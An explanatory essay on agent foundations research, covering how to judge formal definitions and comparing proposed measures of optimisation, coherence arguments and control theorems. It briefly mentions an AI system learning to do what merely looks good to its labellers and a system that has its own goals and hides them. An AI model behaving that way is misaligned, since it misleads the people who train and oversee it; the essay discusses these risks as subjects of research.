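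A method that works without anyone being able to explain why would not count as success. Vanessa Kosoy, in an interview with Will Petillo, described deep learning as roughly this kind of method, since developers found many of its important details by trial and error and nobody has a good theory of why they work so well. Her own programme starts from AIXI and the classical theory of learning from rewards, then looks for what is missing.

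Computability is itself a definition of this kind, since a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. A calculation therefore counts as computable even if no computer could finish it before the Sun burns out. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), a post its author marks as under revision, distinguishes four levels at which people define computation: what a Turing machine can do at all, how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size, what is practical in our universe, and what an actual chip does. Work on the later levels refined the original definition without making it false.

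Results about unlimited machines are most useful when they are negative. If no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether it stops, no laptop can either. But knowing that an unlimited machine could play perfect chess does not show whether a real one could play even moderately well.

The standard of unlimited computing can also mislead researchers by removing the problem they want to study. A reasoner with unlimited time and a complete blueprint of the box from the MIRI agenda could simulate the machine inside and see where the ball came out, so there would be no logical uncertainty left to study. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to AIXI applies here too, because a solution that assumes an agent bigger than its world leaves out the hard part of the problem. Unlimited computing is a good test when researchers can't say what they want a system to do, but a bad one when the difficulty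 comes from the system's limits.

### Definitions that survive optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth sets a more demanding standard, that definitions should still capture the intended concept when a powerful system is trying as hard as it can to satisfy them. This is difficult because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real goal when it is optimised hard.

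Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet factory that planners rewarded for the number of nails it made. It produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

This is easy to miss. Suppose, for example, that the factory gets 1,000 kilograms of steel a month and a nail is usable only if it weighs between 5 and 20 grams.

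| Weight of each nail | Nails made | Usable nails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 g | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 g | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If the machinery can't make nails lighter than 5 grams, the planners will think their measure is excellent, because the factory doubles both its score and its useful output. With better machinery, the manager can raise the score another fivefold and leave the country with no usable nails. The measure was flawed from the start, but the flaw did no harm until the factory got better at pursuing the reward.

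Wentworth thinks the same could happen if people label an AI system's actions as good or bad and train it on the labels. The system may learn to do what *looks* good to the labellers. Even if the labels are perfect, it may learn some other goal that happens to fit them during training but not later, and in both cases the early results look fine.

He denies that every measure must fail like this. His example is a secure device that might leak information by radio. Engineers could design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever eavesdropper might still learn something by using more complicated statistics. A better requirement is zero mutual information:

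$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *X* is the internal signal, *Y* is the radio signal, and each *p* is a probability. The formula gives the average number of bits you learn about one signal by seeing the other.

Suppose *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emits *Y* = *X*². The correlation between them is zero, because the cases *X* = −1 and *X* = 1 cancel. But an eavesdropper who sees *Y* can still tell whether *X* is 0. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify *X* completely. If it were zero, *Y* would have the same probabilities whatever *X* was, and no analysis of *Y* could reveal anything about *X*.

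Wentworth calls a formulation this robust a "True Name". He wants one for human values, if one exists, or for something that could stand in for them. He also wants them for the components of agency, such as goals, optimisation and world models, so that people could inspect a trained system for goals they did not intend. His "acid test" is to show, mathematically and by experiment, that systems fitting the definition also have the other properties we expect of the concept. Computability does very well on this test, because every reasonable new model of step-by-step calculation has turned out to be equivalent to Turing's machines or weaker.

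Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Markets led manufacturers to make good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. People thought the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people have repeatedly got both markets and encryption wrong, because it is hard to tell which parts matter.

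It is less clear whether his example carries over to AI. In the discussion below *Why Agent Foundations?*, one participant suggested judging the claim by a range of examples, not just mutual information. A commenter also pointed out that engineers have to allow for things like hardware failure and can't assume perfect mathematical knowledge of a machine. Zero mutual information in the radio signal doesn't protect against someone who measures the device's power consumption. The definition would still be correct, but the engineers would have applied it to too little of the world, and a powerful AI system might be very good at finding the parts they left out.

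### Lakatos's test

Lakatos would have judged the field by what its theories predicted over many years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw a research programme as a series of theories that share a "hard core" of claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the assumptions around it. Lakatos accepted this, and called the programme progressive, as long as the new theories predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. If the new theories predict nothing new, or their new predictions keep failing, the programme is degenerating.

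The hard core of agent foundations might be the belief that a mathematical theory of agency exists. No single failed definition could refute this, since researchers can always blame the details of that definition. So the test has to be whether researchers learn something from each new definition that they didn't put into it.

Lakatos faced a similar problem when he assessed the work of Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a logic of how evidence supports scientific theories. Carnap was not predicting observations, so Lakatos looked at the problems Carnap was solving. Carnap had begun with an exciting question about science and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each problem had led to smaller ones, and solving some of those made the work look productive. Lakatos thought a programme was in trouble when its researchers solved only problems that the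 programme had created.

This could happen in agent foundations. People want to know whether a powerful AI system will stay safe as it improves itself. This leads them to ask how an agent can trust a smarter successor, then how a formal system can trust its own proofs, and finally how to get around Löb's theorem. Each step is reasonable, but getting around Löb's theorem is progress by this standard only if it helps answer the original question or turns out to matter more than that question.

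Computability passes this test too. Turing showed that a single machine, given the right input, could perform any calculation that any other machine could. In 1900 David Hilbert had asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's suggestion that explaining something already known can count as a new prediction if the theory was not designed to explain it. Similarly, the solution to Hilbert's problem is impressive evidence for a definition of calculation that was not designed to solve it.

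The main risk is judging the programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ scores was a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported differences between generations that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of the hereditarian one. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* asserts that none of the field's progress makes anyone feel closer to its goal. That is a reason to worry, but researchers could feel that way in a failing programme or halfway through a successful one.

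Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, pointed out that if people stop funding degenerating programmes, they will kill some that would have recovered. Lakatos answered that he was only appraising programmes, not telling anyone what to do. Feyerabend replied that a standard that never guides decisions is hardly a standard. Lakatos's approach can therefore help funders describe the record of agent foundations, but not decide how long to wait.

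### Four ways a theory could be useful

A definition could meet all these standards and still be little help to the people building AI. Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* describes four ways theory can affect practice.

The most direct use of a theory is calculation. Newton used his to calculate the paths of projectiles and predict tides. Dovetail doesn't really expect agent foundations to be useful in this way.

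Theory can also prove that something is possible. Einstein's *E* = *mc*² showed that matter could in principle release enormous energy, but not how. Claude Shannon showed that any communication channel has a rate measured in bits, so engineers didn't need separate lines for text, sound and video. The equivalent for AI might be a mathematical description of a system that lets people correct it, which would give engineers good reason to build systems that fit it.

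Other results show that something is impractical, as chaos theory did for forecasting the weather a month ahead. Dovetail would like a comparable result about an AI system that closely approximates a utility maximiser but has a slightly wrong utility function. Many researchers' fears about AI depend on how good or bad the future would probably be if such a system got its way. Dovetail says nobody has a theorem that justifies an answer.

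Finally, the research could produce qualitative laws, which Dovetail thinks are the most likely outcome. For example, programmers prefer a method whose running time grows with the square of the input size to one whose running time grows with the cube. At a billion steps per second, an input of 10,000 items would take the first method a tenth of a second and the second about 17 minutes, but programmers can choose between them without calculating these figures. For AI, a theorem might show that the chance of some bad outcome shrinks exponentially under certain conditions, or that a training method has a nonzero chance of producing a system that accepts correction.

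The last of these would be weak by itself, since a probability of one in a billion is also greater than zero. Dovetail expects that further work would have to add assumptions and find a lower bound on the probability. A qualitative law is also only as reliable as its assumptions about the system and its surroundings, which engineers would need some way to check.

### How soon anyone should be able to tell

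Altair's agenda prompted a dispute about how long researchers can go without knowing whether they are making progress. He expected even incremental results to take years. He thought he should have enough to write up as a paper by the end of his third year, and he hoped for a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of his sixth.

One commenter asked about his feedback loops. The commenter sensed that agent foundations was important, but worried about how anyone would know whether the progress was real, and wondered whether researchers could find out without waiting a few years.

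Another commenter warned that too much emphasis on quick feedback would push people towards whatever is easiest to measure. Einstein noticed something strange about light when he was 16, but took about ten years to turn this into a finished idea. He did very few experiments and was guided largely by his own sense of what a good theory should be like. On this view, a researcher starting a new field often sees something that others don't, and can't expect much useful feedback from them until the idea is worked out.

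The first commenter agreed that this was a real risk, but thought that good research judgement was less mysterious than people make it sound, and that the field had to address the problem. Researchers were being asked to work on feedback "at all", and it seemed premature to conclude that doing so would ruin their research.

The first commenter has the better case. Einstein is a poor guide to how often long, private work succeeds, because we remember him for having been right and hear much less about people who followed a strong intuition for ten years and got nowhere. A participant in *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* points out that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, but researchers can still test a definition on weaker systems or look for counterexamples.

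The history of computability shows that feedback can come quickly without experiments. Turing introduced his machines and sketched a proof that his definition matched Church's in the same paper. It takes much longer to find out whether a definition of agency is useful for the AI systems people actually build. Altair acknowledges that this feedback loop is very long, so he regularly checks that his ideas could still apply to machine learning in principle. That is worth doing, but a sufficiently general definition would pass the check even if it wasn't useful.

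## How a definition is built, with optimisation as the example

To define an agent, researchers would have to say what goals, world models and choices are. Altair decided to begin with optimisation, which is simpler. In his view every agent optimises, but a process can optimise without being an agent. Loosely, a system optimises when it steers its state into a small subset of the states it could have reached. Researchers have proposed formal versions of this idea since at least 2008. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* reports that the field has not accepted any of them, although people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it.

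### Carnap's method

Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a familiar but vague idea with an exact one. The vague idea is the explicandum, and the exact one is the explicatum. In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap accepts that nobody can state the explicandum exactly, but asks people to make it as clear as they can with informal explanations and examples. Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering a concept to advance theory, and takes one example from mineralogy. Mineralogists who follow Friedrich Mohs call one mineral harder than another if the first can scratch the second.

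Carnap had four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar to the old one, so diamond should still be harder than chalk. It should be exact, so that two people with the same samples get the same answer. It should be fruitful, meaning that it leads to more general knowledge than the old concept did, and scratch tests help people identify minerals. It should also be simple, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity only decides between candidates that already meet the other requirements.

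Altair works in much the same way. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* he describes clearing up his own confusion about a concept, defining it formally, trying the definition on key examples and proving theorems about it. Spelled out, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect cases, including some that are clear and some that cause trouble.
2. State the desiderata, which are the conditions a good definition has to meet.
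3. Propose a formal object, such as a formula or a class of systems.
4. Try it on the cases.
5. Find out whether the desiderata can all hold together.
6. Revise the proposal, the desiderata, or sometimes the verdict on a case.

People rarely follow this order. For optimisation, the best-known formula came 15 years before anyone worked out which conditions such a formula could meet.

### The test cases

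Humans and biological evolution are the clear examples of optimisation on Altair's list. In his *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023), he imagines a detached observer watching a person mend a tractor. The person reads a manual and drives to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal, and the observer notices nothing unusual until, much later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. Evolution has no central part and no target written down anywhere, but it behaves very differently from the ordinary random chemistry on a planet's surface.

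A gas at thermal equilibrium is a clear negative case. Its molecules keep moving, but the gas as a whole isn't going anywhere.

The ball and the bottle cap are harder cases. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever you release it, which fits the loose description of optimisation, but few people would find this impressive. A bottle cap, just by staying in place, keeps water inside a tiny part of the space it could otherwise spread through. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Filan used the cap as a counterexample to definitions under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved with the system than without it. He gives Abram Demski much of the credit for the example.

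Filan later noticed that such definitions also fail in the other direction, by excluding things that do optimise. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from philosophical debates about moral responsibility. Suppose one robot tidies a room while another stands by, ready to take over if the first stops. The first robot is surely optimising, but the room would have ended up just as tidy without it.

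### Yudkowsky's measure in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). You need a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which gives the probability *p* of each outcome if nothing were optimising. If the system reaches outcome *x*, its optimisation power is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

The sum is the baseline probability of doing at least as well as *x*. Every time that probability halves, the score goes up by one bit.

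For example, suppose a machine lays out ten coins and we rank the arrangements by number of heads. If the coins would otherwise fall at random, there are 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and only one is all heads. If the machine produces that one, it scores 10 bits. If it produces nine heads, 11 arrangements are at least as good, so it scores about 6.5 bits.

Now suppose the coins are bent. The machine still produces ten heads, but the baseline is different.

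| Chance of heads without the machine | Chance of ten heads | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 bits |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 90% | about 1 in 3 | 1.5 bits |

Yudkowsky used the choice of baseline to explain why people said in 2008 that machines weren't intelligent at all. They took for granted any solution a person would find obvious, so a program seemed to have done nothing unless it found a better one.

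Even a state in the middle of the ranking scores one bit, because half the baseline probability lies above it. Altair therefore prefers to subtract the starting state's score from the final state's. With ten fair coins, going from five heads to ten scores 9.3 bits, leaving the coins alone scores zero, and ending with fewer heads gives a negative score.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, argued at length about the baseline. One imagined a robot that tidies a room which would otherwise have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits. Another worried that these bits exist only in the observer's mind, since someone who knew everything would already know that the robot was going to tidy the room. The reply was that the baseline describes the room *without* the robot. You could estimate it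 by setting up the same mess twice and leaving the robot out once. This method works well for robots but not for the history of life on Earth, which nobody can rerun.

Someone could also choose the ranking after the fact. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is the best possible outcome for somebody who wanted exactly that sequence, so it would count as 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky answers that positing a goal has to shorten your description of what happens. Describing this goal takes 30 bits, the same as describing the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description. A goal of "all heads" is much shorter to state.

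A high score isn't always evidence for an optimiser, either. One early commenter pointed out that if every optimiser reliably achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

The formula does well on several of Altair's cases. Humans and evolution score highly on any sensible ranking. The gas scores close to zero if we rank its states by how evenly the gas is spread, since almost all of them rank about the same. The ball's score depends on how much we know. In Altair's version, space probes land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. This is very surprising to somebody who expected them to stay where they landed, but not to somebody with a map of the crater.

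The bottle cap is a real problem for this measure. If an uncapped bottle would keep its water through a day in a bag only once in 1,024 days, the cap scores 10 bits, the same as the machine that laid out ten heads.

### Flint: steering despite disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by robustness rather than improbability. Flint describes an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set, called the basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised.

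One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring its square closer to 2. If you change the guess to 3 halfway through, the program takes a different path but still ends at 1.41421. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash if you overwrote an important variable like that. People building a house can also recover from interference, since they will put back a wall that somebody removes overnight.

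Under this definition, a bottle cap no longer counts as an optimiser. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A gas fails for a related reason, since nearly all of its possible states are already at or close to equilibrium. A table of moving billiard balls isn't an optimising system either, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

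Flint accepts that a ball in a valley does count as an optimising system, and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If you add a robot that lifts the ball over any barrier in its way, the system can cope with many more disturbances than it could with gravity alone. Dovetail also accepts that such simple systems optimise, and expects the more interesting optimisers to be agents. The researchers kept the definition and changed their minds about the ball, which Carnap's method allows because the new concept only has to be similar to the old one.

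Flint suggests that the robot also differs from the ball in how easily it can be redirected. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball to the top of the hill, but no tiny change would make gravity do that. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells. Flint thinks systems as easy to redirect as the robot may be close to what we mean by agents.

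The definition has difficulties. To call the target set "smaller", we need a way to count states. Suppose we describe a system in more detail by including ten switches that it always turns off. The number of possible starting states is multiplied by 1,024 while the number of target states stays the same, so the system looks like a much better optimiser even though it does nothing more impressive. The target also has to stay fixed, which makes evolution hard to fit, because what counts as well adapted changes as other species evolve. And if we sealed the builders in a chamber, their power would run out and everything inside would eventually decay into a gas. To avoid this, Flint proposes either a time limit or an outside source of power.

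### Trying to include utility

Neither approach accounts for *how much* better one outcome is than another. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) pointed out that we needn't fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to derive a measure of optimisation from utility, as Shannon had derived a measure of information from probability.

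The difficulty is that utility has no fixed scale. If you multiply all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, the agent makes the same choices. The route planner from the beginning would take the same road whether it counted in minutes or seconds, so a measure of how well it optimises shouldn't depend on the unit either.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried replacing Yudkowsky's share of probability with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best one provides 4/7 of the total, so reaching it scores about 0.8 bits. Now add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 that cannot happen. Measured from −1,000, the best outcome provides only 1,004/3,007 of the total, and reaching it scores about 1.6 bits. According to the post, such an outcome makes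 the score arbitrarily low, but under the post's own formula the score rises towards Yudkowsky's original value. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

They then looked at a result of Wentworth's, which turns utilities into probabilities by making an outcome twice as probable for each extra unit of utility. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome, using a code based on those probabilities. But this makes each unit of utility equal to one bit, so doubling all the utilities also doubles the amount of optimisation.

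### Seven conditions

In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stated what they wanted before looking for another formula. They compare two probability distributions over outcomes, the default *p* and the distribution *p*ₐ that results from an action *a*. They had seven desiderata:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
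- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: if you choose between two actions at random, your score is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely you are to take each.
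- Interesting and not weird: the measure should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and shouldn't depend on things like impossible outcomes.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes an action might have, fails three of these. Suppose the same three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits, which breaks strict monotonicity. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits when it should score zero. The measure also fails continuity, because if the worst outcome gradually improves until it is as good as the middle one, the score for reaching the middle suddenly drops from 0.58 bits to zero.

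No clever repair will produce something very different from expected utility while keeping the first six conditions. The proof is short:

1. Because of convex-linearity, the score for an action must be the average of separate scores for its possible outcomes.
2. Because of strict monotonicity, those averages must rank actions in the same order as expected utility does.
3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two sets of numbers which rank all gambles in the same way can differ only in their zero point and their unit. In the example, the middle outcome is exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst, so its score must be 3/4 of the way from the worst score to the best.
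4. Doing nothing must score zero, which fixes the zero point.

All that remains is the unit. Every measure that meets the six conditions therefore has the form

$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]}{s(p,u)}$$

where the top line is the gain in expected utility and *s* is a positive unit that grows in proportion to the utilities. It could be the gap between the best outcome and the worst, for example. With that unit, guaranteeing the middle outcome scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08. We do have to leave out an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If you keep halving an agent's utilities, its score stays the same, but it must be zero at complete indifference, so there has to be a jump.

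MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't find this kind of measure interesting, because it is just expected utility in different units. Each of the proposals they consider lacks some other desirable property.

| Measure | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Share of expected utility above the worst outcome | the same three, and it is weird |
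| Altair's 2012 proposal | invariance under translation |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | convex-linearity |
| Expected utility in new units | it is not interesting |

Altair's early proposal amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the initial expected utility. A gain from 1 to 2 scores 1, but adding 100 to every utility lowers the score to about 0.01. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel didn't find this proposal interesting either.

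Scott Garrabrant's proposal is the most original. He asks for the smallest disturbance to the default that would have produced a result at least as good, so an action that turns the world upside down for a modest gain gets credit only for the gain. The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+} = \min_{p' \succeq p_a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

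A similar term covers actions that make things worse. Suppose a good outcome has a 50 per cent chance by default, and an action raises this to 75 per cent. The action's score is 0.21 bits. If you toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the action, the chance of the good outcome is 62.5 per cent and the score is 0.05 bits. Convex-linearity would require 0.10 bits, half the original score. An action's score therefore cannot be calculated as a probability-weighted average of scores for individual outcomes.

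MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this measure "not obviously weird", but it gives an infinite score in the simple case where the action makes the good outcome certain. Yudkowsky's formula gives one bit in that case, as would exchanging the two distributions in the divergence. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that other measures of disturbance are possible.

### What the conflict reveals, and what is left to choose

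The post's title describes an impossibility result, which is a little strong. The first six conditions are compatible, and whether they conflict with the seventh depends on what someone finds interesting. A commenter on the earlier post had suggested measuring an action's improvement in expected utility in standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the typical spread of utility under the default. This measure has the form of the equation above, so it meets all six conditions whenever utility under the default is uncertain. If ten heads is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the machine with fair coins scores about 32 standard deviations, which is arguably more informative than expected utility alone. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe their theorem as only moderately strong evidence that no good measure meets all the conditions.

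The theorem still helps to clarify what people meant by "optimisation". One reader of the post questioned strict monotonicity with the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to count as more optimisation, even though the robbery may well be harder. The reply conceded that measuring difficulty was reasonable, but suggested that we might only want to give credit for *useful* optimisation.

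How unlikely a result was and how much somebody gains from it are different ideas, but they usually go together, which is why one word can cover both. Mineralogists had a similar problem with "hard", which can mean difficult to scratch or difficult to break. A diamond can scratch steel but will shatter under a hammer. Mohs chose scratching, and nobody thinks he was wrong about what hardness really is.

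Altair makes a comparable choice. He thinks optimisation needs only a ranking, and that utilities become necessary with agents, which have to choose between gambles. On this view it doesn't matter much that Yudkowsky's formula violates conditions about expected utility. The choice is reasonable if the aim is to count evolution and balls rolling into valleys as optimisation. It is less helpful for estimating how much an AI system could gain or damage, because a thousand bits of optimisation might make almost no difference to either.

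Purpose is probably the best guide to such choices, but the 2023 work contains little about it. *Optimisation Measures* raises the worry that following Shannon so closely put form before substance, and that a search like this needs clear uses to guide it. Shannon's work had a clear use because engineers needed to send messages. Carnap's test of fruitfulness can't be applied until somebody uses a measure to prove something, for instance that a system has to model its surroundings to optimise well.

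The baseline is the hardest choice to settle by purpose alone. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), Demski considers a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score your friend in bits, you have to compare the journey with one in which the driver turns at random, which you wouldn't expect to reach the airport. To construct this baseline, you have to ignore your friend's goal but keep everything else you know about the city, the car and the roads. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would have to detect agents first. If so, this kind of measure can help researchers check whether a suspected agent is one, but they can't use it to find agents in the first place.

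## Testing definitions by proving what follows from them

Researchers can tailor a definition to fit their examples, so a better test, in the spirit of Lakatos, is whether they can use it to prove something they didn't build into it. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) gives the example of Claude Shannon, who derived his measure of information from a few intuitive conditions. People found this derivation a very good reason to adopt the measure.

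Altair would like a similar theorem about agents. His working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a world model, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent, by steering many different environments towards some outcome, must also have these parts inside. Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem* calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces it within the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) made it better known, and Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on it.

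The answer matters because many arguments about dangerous AI begin with a particular internal design, such as a system that has its own goals and hides them. People then argue informally about how likely training is to produce that design. Altair wants to replace these arguments with proofs, and he would find a disproof just as exciting.

### Coherence arguments

The best-known theorem that starts from an agent's choices is the one von Neumann and Morgenstern proved about gambles. It assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

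- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10 per cent chance of A to a 10 per cent chance of B when the other 90 per cent is the same, and likewise for any other percentage.

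The theorem shows that there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. None of the conditions mentions utility, so this result follows from them without being assumed.

A coherence argument tries to show that a capable agent will meet such conditions, because otherwise it will do badly by its own standards. Suppose a program prefers a ticket to Athens to one to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens, and will pay £1 to swap its ticket for one it prefers. If it starts with Athens, it pays £1 for Cairo, then £1 for Berlin, then £1 for Athens. It now has its original ticket and £3 less, and it will lose another £3 each time it repeats the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

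The money-pump argument gives weaker support for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a canoe, and still has none when £1 is added to the canoe. It might swap the canoe and £1 for the violin, then swap the violin for the canoe alone, ending up £1 poorer. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. This rule protects it from the pump without requiring it to rank the violin against the canoe. Defenders of the argument can reply that once this agent has the violin, it acts as if it preferred violins to canoes, so after many such choices it may look a lot like a maximiser.

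People also object that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. The ticket program could be maximising utility if swapping tickets itself adds utility, so that "Athens after Berlin" is a better outcome for it than "Athens at the start". In general, any system, even a rock or a robot that only twitches, maximises utility if you assign a utility of 1 to its actual complete history and 0 to every other possible history.

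One reply is to decide beforehand what counts as an outcome. If only the final ticket and the final amount of money count, no utility function fits the program's trades. The claim is then no longer trivial, but somebody has to justify describing the outcomes that way. Another reply is Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal should shorten the description of what a system does, which rules out a utility function that just lists the robot's twitches. Competition or training may also remove systems that waste resources, which would be a reason to expect coherent choices about those resources, though not about everything else.

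It is still unclear how far the argument applies. A critic of Altair's *Agent foundations* complained that there are many terrible arguments for treating the relevant agents as utility maximisers, and asked Altair whether he had a complete answer to what coherence arguments prove. The critic also sees people as close to ideal agents in some ways and far from them in others.

Even if a powerful AI satisfied the conditions, we would learn little about its internal structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) points out that theorems of this family can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy of acting at random, which requires learning nothing about the world. The theorems show that a system acts *as if* it had a world model and values, but the agent structure problem is whether it really has them.

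### Three theorems about control

Control theorists and physicists have tried to show that a system has to model its surroundings to control them. The most famous result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Their paper is titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", and people often take this to mean that anything that controls its environment well must contain a predictive model of it.

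The theorem proves much less. It concerns a regulator that sees the state of the system and chooses a response. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest good regulators always give the same response to the same state, and Conant and Ashby called this fixed pairing of states and responses a model. But as Richens and colleagues note, the response can be the same for every state. If closing a ship's hatch keeps the hold dry in any weather, a good regulator can keep the hatch closed all the time, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it would be a model of the weather.

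The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, gives a more substantial kind of model. Suppose a room would be at 10 degrees without heating, each unit of heater power adds one degree, and the target is 20. A thermostat that supplies four units for each degree of error settles at 18 degrees, because an error of two degrees produces the eight units needed to hold the room there. Adding a constant ten units would remove the error, but it would come back if the heater got weaker or the weather got colder.

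A controller that keeps adjusting the power as long as there is any error will settle at exactly 20 in all of these cases. When there is no error, the power level it stores stays constant, just as the outside disturbance does. In this sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, it would need a component that does the same.

The standard version of the principle applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. In these systems, a controller needs such a component to remove the error completely in the long run, even when the system it controls changes slightly. The component only has to reproduce the pattern of the disturbance, not represent the room or the heater. A controller with one fixed target also doesn't need to plan.

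Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's theorem, from the early 2000s, connects control with information for a much wider range of systems. It measures control by how far an action reduces uncertainty about a system's state:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction, in bits, that a controller achieves when its action can depend on the state. The first term on the right is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing the state. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the starting state *X* and the action *C*.

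For example, suppose a robot can flip any of ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, or ten bits of uncertainty. If the robot can't see the switches, it can't reduce this uncertainty, because all 1,024 arrangements are still equally likely whichever switches it flips. If it can see six, it can turn those six off and remove six bits. It needs to see all ten to be sure of turning them all off.

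This is close to what agent foundations researchers are looking for, since a given amount of steering requires a given amount of information. But if there is a master switch that turns everything off, the robot can remove all ten bits without looking. The information also doesn't have to be part of a model. Ten wires, each running from a switch to its own motor, would carry all ten bits without storing or predicting anything.

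### Adapting to changes in the world

Researchers can rule out wires and closed hatches by requiring the system to succeed in a wider range of situations. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent which adapts well enough to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model records which things cause which others, not just which occur together.

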